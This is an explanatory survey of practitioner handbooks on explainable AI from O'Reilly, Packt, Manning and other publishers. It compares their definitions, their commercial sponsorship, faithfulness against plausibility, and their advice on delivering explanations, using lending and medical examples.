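# Practitioner handbooks on explainable AI from technical publishers

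## What are these handbooks, and who writes them?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the practice of explaining why a machine learning system produced a particular output. Since about 2018, O'Reilly, Packt, Manning and a few other technical publishers have sold handbooks that teach working data scientists how to do this, usually with Python code. These readers build software that scores borrowers, patients or customers, and someone eventually asks them to justify a score.

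Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she asks why. The bank used a model, a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases, here the records of earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. Each fact the model receives about her, such as her income or existing debt, is an input feature. The model returns only a number, say a 30% chance of default, and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. A data scientist at the bank therefore has to work out the reasons. Hall and Gill (2019) write in *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* that a person wrongly denied a loan can hardly argue an appeal without knowing how the model reached its decision.

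The data scientist can prepare for her question in two ways. One is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough that its structure serves as the explanation. A short decision tree might include a rule that rejects every applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, and the bank could read her that rule. The other is to train whatever model predicts best and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate technique produces after training. The handbooks teach both, and most of their best-known techniques are post-hoc.

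Many of those techniques produce a feature attribution, which is a number for each input measuring how much it contributed to the prediction, relative to some reference such as the average applicant. SHAP is a family of attribution methods that divides the prediction among the inputs by Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain. Suppose the model uses only income and debt, and its average prediction is 10%. Knowing only the woman's income raises the expected prediction to 16%, knowing only her debt raises it to 22%, and knowing both raises it to 30%. Income adds 6 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, which averages to 7. Debt adds 12 or 14, which averages to 13. Together they add up to 20 points, the gap between her prediction and the average. With ten features there are more than 3.6 million orders in which to add them, so software usually takes shortcuts.

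LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead generates many fictional applicants similar to the woman, runs the model on each of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores, giving most weight to the applicants most like her. It then reports the simple model, which might show that for applicants like her, each extra thousand dollars of debt raises the predicted risk by a percentage point.

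If the bank also used a model to estimate her house's value from a photograph, the data scientist might produce a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that an attribution method gives the most weight. A counterfactual explanation, which can apply to images or to tables of income and debt, states which changes to the inputs would have changed the outcome. For example, with $10,000 less debt, her predicted risk would have been 20% and the bank would have approved her.

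Any of these could go into a letter to the applicant. It would then be an explanation as a deliverable, made for a particular person and judged by whether it helps her or meets a duty the bank owes her. The data scientist may also want to know for her own purposes what the model computes, for instance whether it has learned to use postcode as a proxy for something else. This is explanation as discovery, and it is judged by whether predictions based on it hold up in experiments on the model. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the same SHAP plot can be used for both.

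### The main titles

The earliest of these handbooks is a short introduction by Hall and Gill (2018), which O'Reilly published in spring 2018 and reissued in a second edition in August 2019. Packt then published two long, code-heavy books, *Hands-On Explainable AI (XAI) with Python* (Rothman, 2020) and *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* (Masís, 2021), the latter with a second edition (Masís, 2023). In 2022, Manning published *Interpretable AI* (Thampi, 2022) in May, Packt published *Applied Machine Learning Explainability Techniques* (Bhattacharya, 2022) in July, and O'Reilly published *Explainable AI for Practitioners* (Munn and Pitman, 2022) in October. O'Reilly added *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (Hall, Curtis and Pandey, 2023) the following April. Apress has also published books of this kind, including *Practical explainable AI using Python* (2022), a guide built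 around Python libraries.

| Book | Publisher and date | Length | Stated readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Gill, first edition | O'Reilly, 2018 | About 37 pages | Data scientists, above all in banking, insurance and healthcare | Motives, definitions, a taxonomy of techniques, tests of explanations |
| Hall and Gill, second edition | O'Reilly, 2019 | About 54 pages | The same, and practitioners in almost any industry | Adds debugging, newer interpretable models, limitations |
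| Rothman | Packt, 2020 | 12 chapters | Python users, data analysts, AI project managers | SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, fairness tools, chatbots |
| Masís, first edition | Packt, 2021 | 736 pages | Data scientists, developers, data stewards | Interpretable models, post-hoc methods, bias, robustness |
| Masís, second edition | Packt, 2023 | 606 pages | Data scientists, engineers, technology professionals | Revised, with causal inference and robustness again |
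| Thampi | Manning, 2022 | 328 pages | Data scientists and engineers who know Python | Interpretable models, SHAP, LIME, image networks, fairness |
| Bhattacharya | Packt, 2022 | 306 pages | Machine learning experts | Concepts, then practice with nine Python frameworks |
| Munn and Pitman | O'Reilly, 2022 | 276 pages | Experienced engineers and data scientists | Techniques for tables, images and text |
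| Hall and colleagues | O'Reilly, 2023 | 466 pages | Data scientists working on real-world systems | Explanation within risk management, with privacy and security |

The publishers' difficulty labels are unreliable. O'Reilly's site lists the English edition of Munn and Pitman as "beginner to intermediate", but the description below the label is written for experienced engineers. All of the books require some programming knowledge. The two short Hall and Gill editions are the best in the table for a manager who wants to know what to ask of a data science team.

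The advice also changed quickly between those two editions. In 2018 Hall and Gill called the conflict between accuracy and interpretability a fundamental trade-off. They defended post-hoc methods by arguing that an approximate explanation of an accurate model may be at least as valuable as an exact explanation of a rough one. Much of the later literature depends on this argument. They illustrated it with two drawings. In the first, a straight line predicts a customer's purchases from age; it is easy to explain, but its predictions are mediocre. In the second, a curve follows the true pattern closely, and short line segments explain it piece by piece. The drawings show that the claim can be true, but not how often it holds for a real lender's model.

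The same edition describes a problem the loan officer would face. A linear model trained on income and interest rate has essentially one best solution, so retraining it on slightly different records barely changes the weight of each input. A more complex algorithm can produce many models of nearly equal accuracy that weigh the two inputs differently, and each would give a different explanation for the same borrower. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the multiplicity of good models in 2001. Hall and Gill conclude that practitioners should apply several techniques to a model and look for results that agree. This is sensible, but agreement is weaker evidence when the techniques share an assumption.

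By 2019, Hall and Gill were writing that the trade-off "has been broken", and that perhaps it never existed. They pointed to newer models that are both flexible and readable, such as explainable boosting machines, which add up a separate curve for each input, and gradient boosting machines under monotonic constraints. A monotonic constraint lets the prediction move in only one direction as an input rises, so that more debt can never lower an applicant's predicted risk. The first edition already included a commercial example from lending, NeuroDecision from the credit bureau Equifax, which puts simple constraints on a neural network so that it can produce the reason codes regulators require. Hall and Gill reported that it was somewhat more accurate than conventional regression.

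Rothman's book is the most eclectic of the group. It opens with an invented medical case in which a doctor's program combines a patient's Google location history with records of infected mosquitoes in Chicago to diagnose West Nile virus. He then discusses a self-driving car that must decide whether to break a traffic rule to save pedestrians. The SHAP chapter works through the Shapley calculation for two words in a film review, "good" and "excellent", before turning to the SHAP library. In later chapters he builds a chatbot that gives explanations in conversation. The readers he names include project managers who have contractual and legal duties to explain a system when the client accepts it.

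Masís organises his chapters as missions. In the first edition, he sets the reader a problem, such as predicting flight delays or examining a score that courts use to estimate reoffending, then prepares the data, applies the methods and assesses the mission. Several methods get a section on their disadvantages. He then devotes a third of the book not to explanation but to what he calls tuning for interpretability: choosing fewer inputs, reducing bias, imposing monotonic constraints, and making image classifiers more resistant to deliberately misleading pictures. He says the book is for data scientists "under increasing pressures to explain the workings of AI systems".

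Thampi begins with models that a person can read directly, such as linear regression and decision trees, and works up to deep networks. His coverage of deep networks includes network dissection, a technique for checking which recognisable concepts, such as textures or objects, particular units in an image network respond to. Masís's first edition also has a chapter that shows an image classifier's intermediate activations, the numbers its inner layers compute. So the older handbooks look inside models as well as at their inputs and outputs.

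Munn and Pitman's *Explainable AI for Practitioners* organises its material by data type, with a chapter each on tables, images and text, followed by one on how people interact with explanations. Hall and colleagues treat explanation as one part of a larger programme that also includes model validation, bias management, data privacy and security. Their book includes a guide to the risk management framework of NIST, the United States standards agency.

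### Employers and sponsors

Several authors worked for companies that sell machine learning software. O'Reilly's descriptions of both editions of the introduction present Hall and Gill as staff of H2O.ai, which sells Driverless AI, a platform that builds models automatically and, according to its advertising, explains them. According to *Erklärbare KI für Praktiker*, the German edition of Munn and Pitman's book (Munn and Pitman, 2024), Munn is a research software engineer at Google who earlier helped Google Cloud customers build and deploy models, and Pitman leads the Explainable AI team at Google Cloud. Google also lists the book among its research publications, under Pitman (2022).

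Manning's author page for Thampi places him at an unnamed "large tech company" and, before that, at Microsoft as a lead data scientist. The German bookseller Schweitzer, which sells the e-book of Masís's second edition under the names of Masís, Molak and Rothman (2024), describes Masís as a climate and agronomic data scientist at Syngenta. Syngenta is an agribusiness company that uses models on crops and has no obvious explanation software to sell.

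The 2019 edition of Hall and Gill is the clear case of sponsorship, as distinct from employment. According to its copyright page, the work is part of a collaboration between O'Reilly and H2O. The copy on H2O.ai's website opens with a full-page advertisement for Driverless AI and a 21-day free trial. The advertised features are also the subjects of the text that follows: interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and basic tests for disparate impact, meaning outcomes that differ too much between demographic groups.

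One copy of the 2018 edition has "Compliments of Dataiku" on its cover, so Dataiku, which sells its own data science platform, gave away a text by two H2O.ai employees with illustrations credited to H2O.ai. That copy has no collaboration notice on its copyright page. A third short title, Hall, Gill and Cox (2020), *Responsible Machine Learning*, is 67 pages of advice for organisations, and H2O.ai's website offers it too. That offer alone does not make it a sponsored report, because a vendor may distribute a publication without having paid for its production.

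The collaboration notice links to a statement of editorial independence, in which O'Reilly says that sponsors do not approve content or editorial direction, that outside authors always work with one of its editors, and that it has the final say. Sponsors may see a high-level summary to judge whether the material is relevant to them. O'Reilly has an interest in being believed, but its statement is specific enough to show where sponsors could still have influence. By choosing which projects to back, a vendor has some say over which subjects get a free, well-edited introduction, even if it never edits the text.

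The authors' change of mind about accuracy is the most obvious place to look for commercial bias. The claim that you can "have your accuracy and interpretability cake...and eat it too" appears in the edition with the collaboration notice, and it benefits a company that sells accurate models with explanations attached. But both authors already worked for H2O.ai when they wrote the opposite in 2018. For the new view they cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whose paper of late 2018 urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions, a position that conflicts with the interests of a company selling post-hoc explanations. They also advise readers to prefer more interpretable models where people's lives are at stake, and they point to Microsoft's free software for building them. If the sponsorship had an influence, it was most likely on what the book covers and on its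 general optimism about tools. None of this is evidence that a particular technical statement is false, and readers have to check those statements as they would in any other book.

The Google connection calls for similar caution, because someone who leads an explanation team knows how such tools fail in use but has also spent years arguing for their use. The publisher's description of Munn and Pitman's book lists Keras and TensorFlow, which are associated with Google, but also PyTorch and Hugging Face, which began elsewhere.

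### What has aged

The definition of a Shapley value hasn't changed since 2018, but the code that computes it depends on libraries that keep changing. Bhattacharya teaches nine frameworks: LIME, SHAP, TCAV, ALIBI, DALEX, Explainerdashboard, InterpretML, ELI5 and DiCE. Rothman uses SHAP, LIME and Alibi along with two visual tools, Facets and the What-If Tool, and Masís's first edition relies on several of the same packages. The more libraries a book uses, the more likely it is that some of its examples will stop working because a library is poorly maintained.

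When an open-source library changes, readers can usually still install an old version alongside an equally old version of Python. They have no such option with hosted services. Rothman's exercises use Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud's explanation platform, Google's Dialogflow chatbot service and a download of the reader's Google location history, and the companies can alter or withdraw any of these without notice. O'Reilly's page for his book specifies TensorFlow 2 but gives no version for SHAP, LIME, Facets or Alibi. A book may still be on sale after its software has stopped receiving fixes, so each library's release history is a better guide and is worth checking before buying. Packt keeps the code for Bhattacharya's book and Masís's second edition in public GitHub repositories, which show when it last changed.

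Publishers still sell the older texts. In May 2025 O'Reilly issued Japanese (Munn and Pitman, 2025) and Chinese (Munn and Pitman, 2025) editions of a 2022 handbook. The pages for both carry a notice that AI did the translation and a request for corrections. Their descriptions repeat the 2022 list of contents item by item, including TensorFlow 2.0, and both editions have 278 pages, the same as the 2024 German edition and two more than the original. This suggests that the 2022 text was translated without revision. A reader who bought either one in 2025 was probably getting advice written before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

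### Newer titles and language models

That timing matters because the refused loan is no longer the typical case. A credit model takes a few dozen inputs and returns one number. A large language model takes a passage of text and produces more text, one fragment at a time, so there are far more inputs and no single score to divide among them. Most of these models are transformers, neural networks that use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different fragments of the text.

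The established handbooks added chapters in response. Masís's second edition lists a new chapter on interpreting transformers for language. *Mastering Transformers* (Yıldırım and Asgari-Chenaghlu, 2024), a 462-page Packt book about building with these models, covers explainable AI for language in chapter 11. *Interpretability and Explainability in AI Using Python* (2025), a 274-page handbook from Orange Education, follows the older plan of interpretable models, plots of feature effects, post-hoc methods and counterfactuals, but its ninth chapter covers transformers and large language models. The bookseller Tomlinsons gives a publication date of 30 January 2026 for *Building Responsible AI with Python* (Masís, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), but the description is about measuring and reducing bias and explaining a model's logic, which are familiar topics in this genre. Manning has added little,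 and the "Interpretable Machine Learning" category in its catalogue holds three items, dated 2021, 2022 and 2024.

Packt's *50 ML Projects To Understand LLMs* (January 2026, 566 pages) is a different kind of handbook. Readers analyze a language model's hidden states, its attention patterns, and the numbers it uses to represent words as data, then change them to see what happens. In activation patching, for example, the reader records internal values while the model processes one sentence, inserts them while it processes another, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the values in that place had some part in producing the answer. The projects also cover ablation, which disables a component to see what the model can no longer do, and causal tracing, which uses similar interventions to find where a piece of information has its effect.

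This book treats explanation as a form of discovery. Its publisher promises experiments to find out why language models behave as they do, and markets the book to data scientists, engineers and researchers who want more than a surface-level understanding. The publisher's description doesn't mention customers, managers or regulators who need the results.

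## What do the books count as an explanation?

Suppose the bank's credit model is a neural network, and the data scientist has made a SHAP plot for every refusal. Her manager asks whether the model is "interpretable" and whether it is "explainable". Under Hall and Gill's 2019 definitions, the network is uninterpretable but at least partly explainable, whereas under Masís's it is interpretable but not fully explainable.

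Hall and Gill apply "explainable" to post-hoc analysis, with LIME and Shapley values as their leading examples. They use "interpretable" both as an umbrella term for whatever a person can understand and for models that are transparent in themselves, which excludes neural networks. Masís sets out his terms in the opening chapter of his first edition, *Interpretation, Interpretability, and Explainability; and Why Does It All Matter?* He defines interpretability as the extent to which people, including non-specialists, can understand a model's inputs and outputs and how one leads to the other. Opaque models can qualify, as long as someone can account for their predictions afterwards. Explainability also requires a human-friendly account of the model's inner workings and its training.

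The other books don't settle the matter. In *Foundational Concepts of Explainability Techniques*, the first chapter of his Packt book, Bhattacharya assigns "interpretability" to questions about how and "explainability" to questions about why, but says in the next sentence that he will use the words interchangeably. Munn and Pitman define explainability as techniques that explain a model on the basis of one or more predictions, and they add that this does not require understanding how the model works. Masís requires that understanding before he will use the word. Comparing advice across these books therefore requires checking each one's definitions first.

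### What the definitions require

The books disagree about what someone has to know before claiming to have explained a model. This disagreement is harder to resolve than their differences in vocabulary, which are a nuisance but which a reader can translate.

In the *Introduction* to their book, Munn and Pitman describe explainability as the idea that someone can put a model's actions into terms that the people using its predictions can understand. In the next chapter, *An Overview of Explainability*, they trace the modern field to a question that persisted in the mid-2010s: "This model works really well…but how?" A technique that requires no knowledge of how the model works can show which inputs change the output, but not how the model produces that output from them.

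Masís defends post-hoc interpretation by comparing it to the way people explain their decisions. Nobody can say exactly how a brain makes a choice, he writes, yet people often trust one another's decisions because they can ask for the reasoning. He says post-hoc interpretation works the same way, except that a human explains the reasoning "on behalf of the model". This difference matters more than Masís allows, because a data scientist, unlike a loan officer explaining his own decision, has to infer from outside how the model reached its decision. Her explanation can be no more reliable than her evidence, however fluent it is.

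Thampi's definition is more demanding but easier to check. In *Path to explainable AI*, the ninth chapter of his book, he asks for an understanding of cause and effect within the system. A person should be able to estimate consistently what the model will predict for a given input, know how it arrived at the prediction and how changes would alter it, and recognise when it has made a mistake. Much of this can be tested. For example, the data scientist could write down the score she expects for each of twenty applications she has not seen, and then run the model to compare.

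The chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's online textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* also gives two parts of that definition, as alternatives. The first defines interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision, and the second as the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result. A person may be able to do one without the other. A loan officer who has watched the model for years might predict its scores well without knowing what causes them, and an applicant might learn why she was refused without being able to predict anyone else's result.

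Hall and Gill distinguish good explanations from interpretable models. They borrow their test for a good explanation from the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin and her colleagues, who call an explanation good "when you can no longer keep asking why". But people stop asking for different reasons. The applicant may stop because the letter satisfied her or because she gave up, while the data scientist may stop because she has reached the model's arithmetic. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) separates simplified models of complex systems from explanations as philosophers and sociologists understand them. It compares such a model to a "do it yourself kit", with which a practitioner can answer what-if questions unaided, though the applicant would need help.

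### Bhattacharya's six criteria

Bhattacharya gives the most explicit list of what makes an explanation good. The examples in the table are his.

| Criterion | What it asks for | Example | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence with prior knowledge | Agreement with what the user already believes | High blood glucose as the reason for predicting diabetes | Reader |
| Fidelity | Truthfulness | A sales forecast explained by past trends alone leaves out demand, competition and production capacity | Model |
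| Abstraction | Brevity, without complicated detail | "It is cloudy and raining nearby", with no mention of humidity or wind speed | Reader |
| Contrast | Comparison with a case that came out differently | An employee likely to leave earns much less than those likely to stay | Both |
| Abnormality | Mention of unusual inputs | A car is electric when most run on gasoline | Both |
| Social fit | Wording that suits the audience | Describing a short sale step by step to someone outside finance | Reader |

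The three criteria marked "Reader" depend on who reads the explanation, and a good writer could meet all three without running the model. Contrast and abnormality are mixed because the reader's expectations determine which comparison is useful and what counts as unusual, while the model determines whether an input affected the prediction.

In the employee example, the explanation gives salary as the reason for the prediction because the employee earns less than colleagues whom the model predicts will stay. She may also have a longer commute, and the model may have relied on that. Comparing employees' records cannot show which difference the model relied on, but rerunning the model with a higher salary would at least show whether salary matters. Bhattacharya writes that good explanations are "not about understanding the inner workings of the models", and he is right that contrastive explanations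 do not require looking inside the network, though they do require experimenting on it.

His account of fidelity is less clear than the others. He equates it with truthfulness, but then says that high-fidelity explanations approximate the model's predictions as a whole, while low-fidelity ones cover a single case or a subset. This confuses accuracy with coverage, because a rule that explains why one applicant was refused can be completely accurate even if it applies to nobody else. Two criteria in his second, auxiliary list, causality and robustness, do concern how the model responds when its inputs change.

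Bhattacharya says he is condensing Molnar. Molnar's *Human-friendly Explanations*, in an edition before the third (2025), lists seven properties of good explanations: they are contrastive, selected, social, focused on the abnormal, truthful, consistent with prior beliefs, and general and probable. Molnar in turn builds on Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other.

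Miller limits his survey mainly to "everyday" explanations of why a particular event happened, as opposed to scientific explanations of general relationships. He reports that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two causes, not all of them. They also prefer unusual causes. Asked why the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, people find the faulty seals a better answer than the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was also necessary, but every shuttle launches into oxygen and most have sound seals.

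Molnar keeps the limit as a warning that anyone debugging a model, or legally required to name every influencing factor, should ignore his list and look for a complete causal account. Bhattacharya's version reduces the warning to two remarks that root cause analysis may require more detail.

Coherence changes the most between Miller and the handbooks. Miller reports the finding that people are more likely to accept an explanation that agrees with what they already believe. He also describes experiments by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which participants could explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several at once. Many chose the single disease even when the figures they had made the combination more likely. Molnar lists coherence as a property of good explanations and, in the same paragraph, calls the preference for explanations that fit prior beliefs confirmation bias. Bhattacharya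 makes coherence his first criterion because he says users trust coherent explanations more, in effect treating a known human error as something to aim for.

Like Bhattacharya, Miller takes that step. He suggests that when the aim is trust, coherence and simplicity might matter as much as likelihood, or even more, and that a less likely explanation might sometimes be preferable if it is more convincing. He notes, however, that the explainer and the recipient then have different goals, since the recipient wants to understand the decision.

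### Faithfulness and plausibility

The handbooks' criteria mix two properties that research on language processing distinguishes, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either one without the other, and that researchers often fail to say which they are measuring. They list the 2017 paper by Lundberg and Lee that introduced SHAP among the works that conflate the two.

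They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they would learn to distrust answers with odd-looking explanations. Every explanation would still be false, since the highlights had nothing to do with how the system decided.

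Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not include human judgements of explanation quality. People can judge whether an explanation sounds right, but anyone who could tell whether it matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

High "fidelity", in one common sense of the word, does not show that an explanation gives a model's actual reasons either. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree fitted to a neural network, researchers measure fidelity by how often the two make the same decision. Suppose everyone with a low income in the bank's records lives in one of four postcodes, and no one else does. A rule based on postcode would then reproduce every decision of a model based on income, but it would be wrong about the reason. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such scores assume two models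 with the same predictions must reason in the same way.

They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find, because an explanation simplifies and so will always depart from the model in some cases. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and asking whether that is enough for the purpose.

An explanation may be sought as a deliverable or for discovery, and it fails differently in each case. A deliverable fails if its recipient cannot follow or use it, or if a regulator or court finds that it falls short of a duty owed to the recipient. An explanation sought for discovery is a claim about what the model computes, and it fails when an experiment on the model contradicts it. For example, if a data scientist concludes that a network ignores postcodes, but changing only an applicant's postcode changes the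 score, her explanation has failed, even if it sounded sensible.

Masís's first worked example shows why the experiment is worth doing even on a simple model. He fits a straight line that predicts weight in pounds from height in inches and gets a coefficient of about 3.43. This means that each additional inch adds about 3.4 pounds to the predicted weight, but he tells readers that, on average, every additional pound goes with 3.4 inches of height. Entering two heights an inch apart reveals the mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing explanations from supposedly interpretable models in the same way as any others.

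Plausibility is never enough for discovery, and faithfulness often matters for the deliverable too. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation she takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome, because she has no reason to doubt it.

### When the model is right and the reader is surprised

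The two purposes conflict most openly when a model has learned something true that its users do not expect. Molnar describes a house-price model that lowers its predictions for a few houses because they are larger. In the example, this pattern is not a mistake, because a complicated interaction with other inputs makes the model's predictions better. But a seller who asks about her valuation believes that bigger houses cost more.

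If the data scientist tells the seller what the model did, the explanation will fail Bhattacharya's first criterion. The data scientist could instead mention only the features that behave as the seller expects, such as the neighbourhood and the age of the roof. Bhattacharya advises roughly this when he recommends building explanations around features with direct relationships to the outcome. The seller would probably be happier, but she would not learn why the model lowered its estimate for her house. Molnar mentions a third option, constraining the model so that size can never lower the price. The explanation would then be both true and agreeable to the seller, but it would describe a different model, and Molnar expects that forcing models to match prior beliefs would reduce accuracy considerably.

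Munn and Pitman's *Introduction* describes two medical cases in which the accurate explanation was not the expected one. In the first, a model that identified disease from chest X-rays did very well in testing but badly in hospitals, and for months its developers could not find out why. They had removed identifying information from the images. One of them made a saliency map, which showed a baffling scatter of red pixels in a lower corner. The pixels turned out to lie on faint pen marks that a radiologist had made where the disease was. Everyone believed the model based its predictions on the lungs, so a team that preferred explanations in line with its prior beliefs would have dismissed the map. The developers built a new dataset without the marks, and the new model performed better in real use, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

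The X-ray model had learned something false about disease, but the second case comes closer to a true surprise. Eye doctors in the UK trained a model on images of the retina and found that it could also predict the patient's sex very accurately, which according to Munn and Pitman was completely new to ophthalmology. The doctors had to consider whether information about sex was leaking into the images some other way. A saliency map showed that the model was relying on the optic nerve and the blood vessels around it. Munn and Pitman report that this convinced the doctors and the work later appeared in *Scientific Reports*.

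They were convinced partly because the map was plausible. The result was unexpected, but the map highlighted anatomy, where an eye doctor would hope to see a real difference between patients. If it had highlighted the border of the photograph, they would have suspected the camera. Prior knowledge is reasonable but limited evidence here, since the map shows which regions influenced the prediction but not which features in them mattered. A direct test would be to obscure the nerve and vessels and see whether the predictions got worse.

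The handbooks encourage discoveries of this kind. Bhattacharya gives new insights as one of the main reasons for explaining models. *Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning*, a chapter in the 2023 handbook by Hall and colleagues, says that explanation techniques can help people learn about faint and interacting signals in their data. Masís lists conservatism, the habit of keeping old beliefs when new information arrives, among the biases that interpretation should help to correct. An explanation that had to agree with the old beliefs would be unlikely to correct that bias.

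One reply is that an explanation must be understood to explain anything. Miller supports this, arguing that extracting and displaying a chain of causes is causal attribution, not yet explanation, and that most lay users could not interpret the chain in any form. A printout of every weight in the bank's neural network would be faithful, but neither the applicant nor the data scientist could use it. Discovery also requires comprehension, because a researcher who cannot follow an account of a model cannot derive a testable prediction from it.

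This is a good argument for abstraction, contrast and social fit, which govern how someone presents an explanation. It is a much weaker argument for coherence, because people can understand a claim that they find hard to believe. The seller can understand the sentence "for houses like yours, the model lowers the price as the size goes up" even if she complains about it or wants to know why.

An accurate account takes more effort to understand. Miller describes an experiment by Todd Kulesza and colleagues in which people received song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Participants understood the recommender most accurately when the explanations were both correct and complete, but these explanations took more time and attention. An applicant reading a letter may not want to make that effort, while a data scientist debugging the model has to.

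Bhattacharya gives an example in which an explanation removes the user's surprise without any loss of accuracy. His drive home usually takes 30 minutes. It is raining, so he expects a longer journey, but an app correctly predicts 30 minutes. If the app explains that traffic is moving at its usual speed, he still doesn't understand why. If it adds that fewer vehicles than usual are on the road, he accepts the prediction at once. The explanation now fits his beliefs because it has given him a new one, which is the best result that coherence can produce. But this depends on the model having used the number of vehicles. If the model never received that number, the statement about quiet roads is only the developer's guess.

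## How do the books teach readers to deliver an explanation?

Once the data scientist has an explanation of the woman's score that she is willing to defend, she still has to give it to the woman, or to her own manager, in a form they can use. The handbooks' advice amounts to six steps: identify the audience, choose a technique, compute the explanation, select what to show, put that into words or a chart, and collect the questions that come back. Munn and Pitman are most useful on the people involved at the start and end of this process, and Masís works through the middle steps with real data.

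*Explaining AI decisions part 2*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, recommends a different order, in which an organisation first chooses the type of explanation the case calls for and then gathers the information for it. For most types, that information can come from the organisation's own governance decisions and documents. If the woman wants to know who at the bank is responsible for refusing her, the bank can't find the answer with a Python library. A data scientist who starts from a handbook of techniques may apply one before checking whether the question requires any computation.

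### Who is it for?

Munn and Pitman sort the people who receive explanations into three groups. Practitioners are the data scientists and engineers who build and run the model. Observers are managers and regulators, who neither build nor use the model. They want explanations so they can validate its performance and build trust that it works as expected. End users either work with the predictions or are affected by them, so the group includes both a doctor and her patient.

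Munn and Pitman describe two medical cases in which people needed different kinds of explanation. The engineers with the failing X-ray model wanted precise explanations that would expose the step where it went wrong. The eye doctors, as end users, wanted a more conceptual explanation that would help them form a hypothesis about why the model could tell men's eyes from women's and give them a reason to trust its predictions. One person can belong to several groups, since data scientists often become experts in the field they serve.

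Two of these groups are too broad for a bank. The loan officer and the refused applicant are both end users, but the officer sees hundreds of scores and can learn when to doubt them, while the applicant sees one letter. The manager and the regulator are both observers, but the manager may have promised the model to her boss, while the regulator's job is to find its faults. An explanation intended to build trust therefore suits the manager better.

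*Trust in Machine Learning*, which IBM researcher Kush Varshney drafted for Manning, distinguishes between these people. Varshney wrote it for experienced data scientists and engineers, but Manning has announced that it will not publish the book. Its chapter *Interpretability and explainability* opens with Hilo, a fictional startup that lends against people's homes. Hilo has promised that anyone may examine its models and that customers will have some recourse against bad decisions. The reader is on the team that has to keep these promises, and the launch is a few months away.

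The chapter has separate sections for regulators, decision makers and affected users. The regulators' section covers interpretable models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, and influence functions, which estimate how much individual training records affected the model. The decision makers' section covers LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. So at Hilo, a regulator would see the model itself, while a loan officer would see an approximation of its behaviour.

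This division is sensible because a regulator has the time and authority to inspect a model, while a loan officer with a queue of applicants does not. But it means Hilo has to consider the regulator before it trains anything. A team that has already built a neural network can offer the regulator a decision tree only as an approximation of the network. Munn and Pitman observe that explainability is often an afterthought, or a request from a boss trying to comply with a new regulation. By then, the team can adapt only the presentation to its audience.

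### Choosing and computing

The choice of technique depends partly on the model. In *CrystalCandle*, Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021), the engineers who built LinkedIn's explanation software, recommend that if the company always uses one kind of model, it use methods designed for that kind, such as TreeSHAP for models built from decision trees, because they are usually faster. If the company may switch to another kind, they recommend LIME or KernelSHAP, which work with any model.

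Munn and Pitman give a lending example of the second approach. Accenture Labs generated counterfactual explanations for home equity loans and showed that it could keep producing them when it changed the underlying model. A bank can therefore keep the same letter template, though the reasons in the letter may change because two models can reject the same applicant based on different factors.

The choice of method also depends on the audience. The X-ray engineers used Integrated Gradients, which starts from a baseline image, such as an all-black one, and generates a series of images that gradually approach the real X-ray. The engineers run the model on each image and combine the results into a saliency map. This level of detail was useful for finding the fault, because the cause was a few faint pen strokes. The eye doctors' map came from XRAI, which highlights whole regions. A doctor can recognise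 the optic nerve much more easily in a highlighted region than in a scatter of pixels.

### Selecting the results and wording them

The second edition of Masís's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* gives a long worked example of the next two steps. The reader plays an analyst at a national health ministry during a cardiovascular disease epidemic. The minister wants to know which risk factors the ministry can address and whether a model can explain individual cases. The analyst starts with 70,000 patient records, deletes the roughly 1.8% with impossible blood pressures, and fits a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability.

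A minister would not know how to interpret the raw weights, such as the 0.4931 for cholesterol. Masís converts this weight into a statement about odds, the probability that a patient has the disease divided by the probability that she does not. Each additional unit of cholesterol multiplies the odds by 1.64, if everything else stays the same.

This is correct, but the minister could misread it in two ways. First, a "unit" sounds like a laboratory measurement, but here it is a whole grade, because the data record cholesterol only as normal, above normal or well above normal. Second, odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. A patient with a 20% chance of disease has odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 1.64 gives 0.41, or a probability of about 29%, whereas multiplying 20% by 1.64 gives 33%. It would be clearer to say that, for such a patient, a rise from normal to above-normal cholesterol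 goes with an increase in predicted risk from 20% to about 29%.

In his introduction to odds, Masís mistakenly converts odds of 1.5 to a base-10 logarithm, 0.176. His code uses natural logarithms, which would give 0.405. A reader who enters 0.176 into the function he recommends will get 1.19 instead of 1.5.

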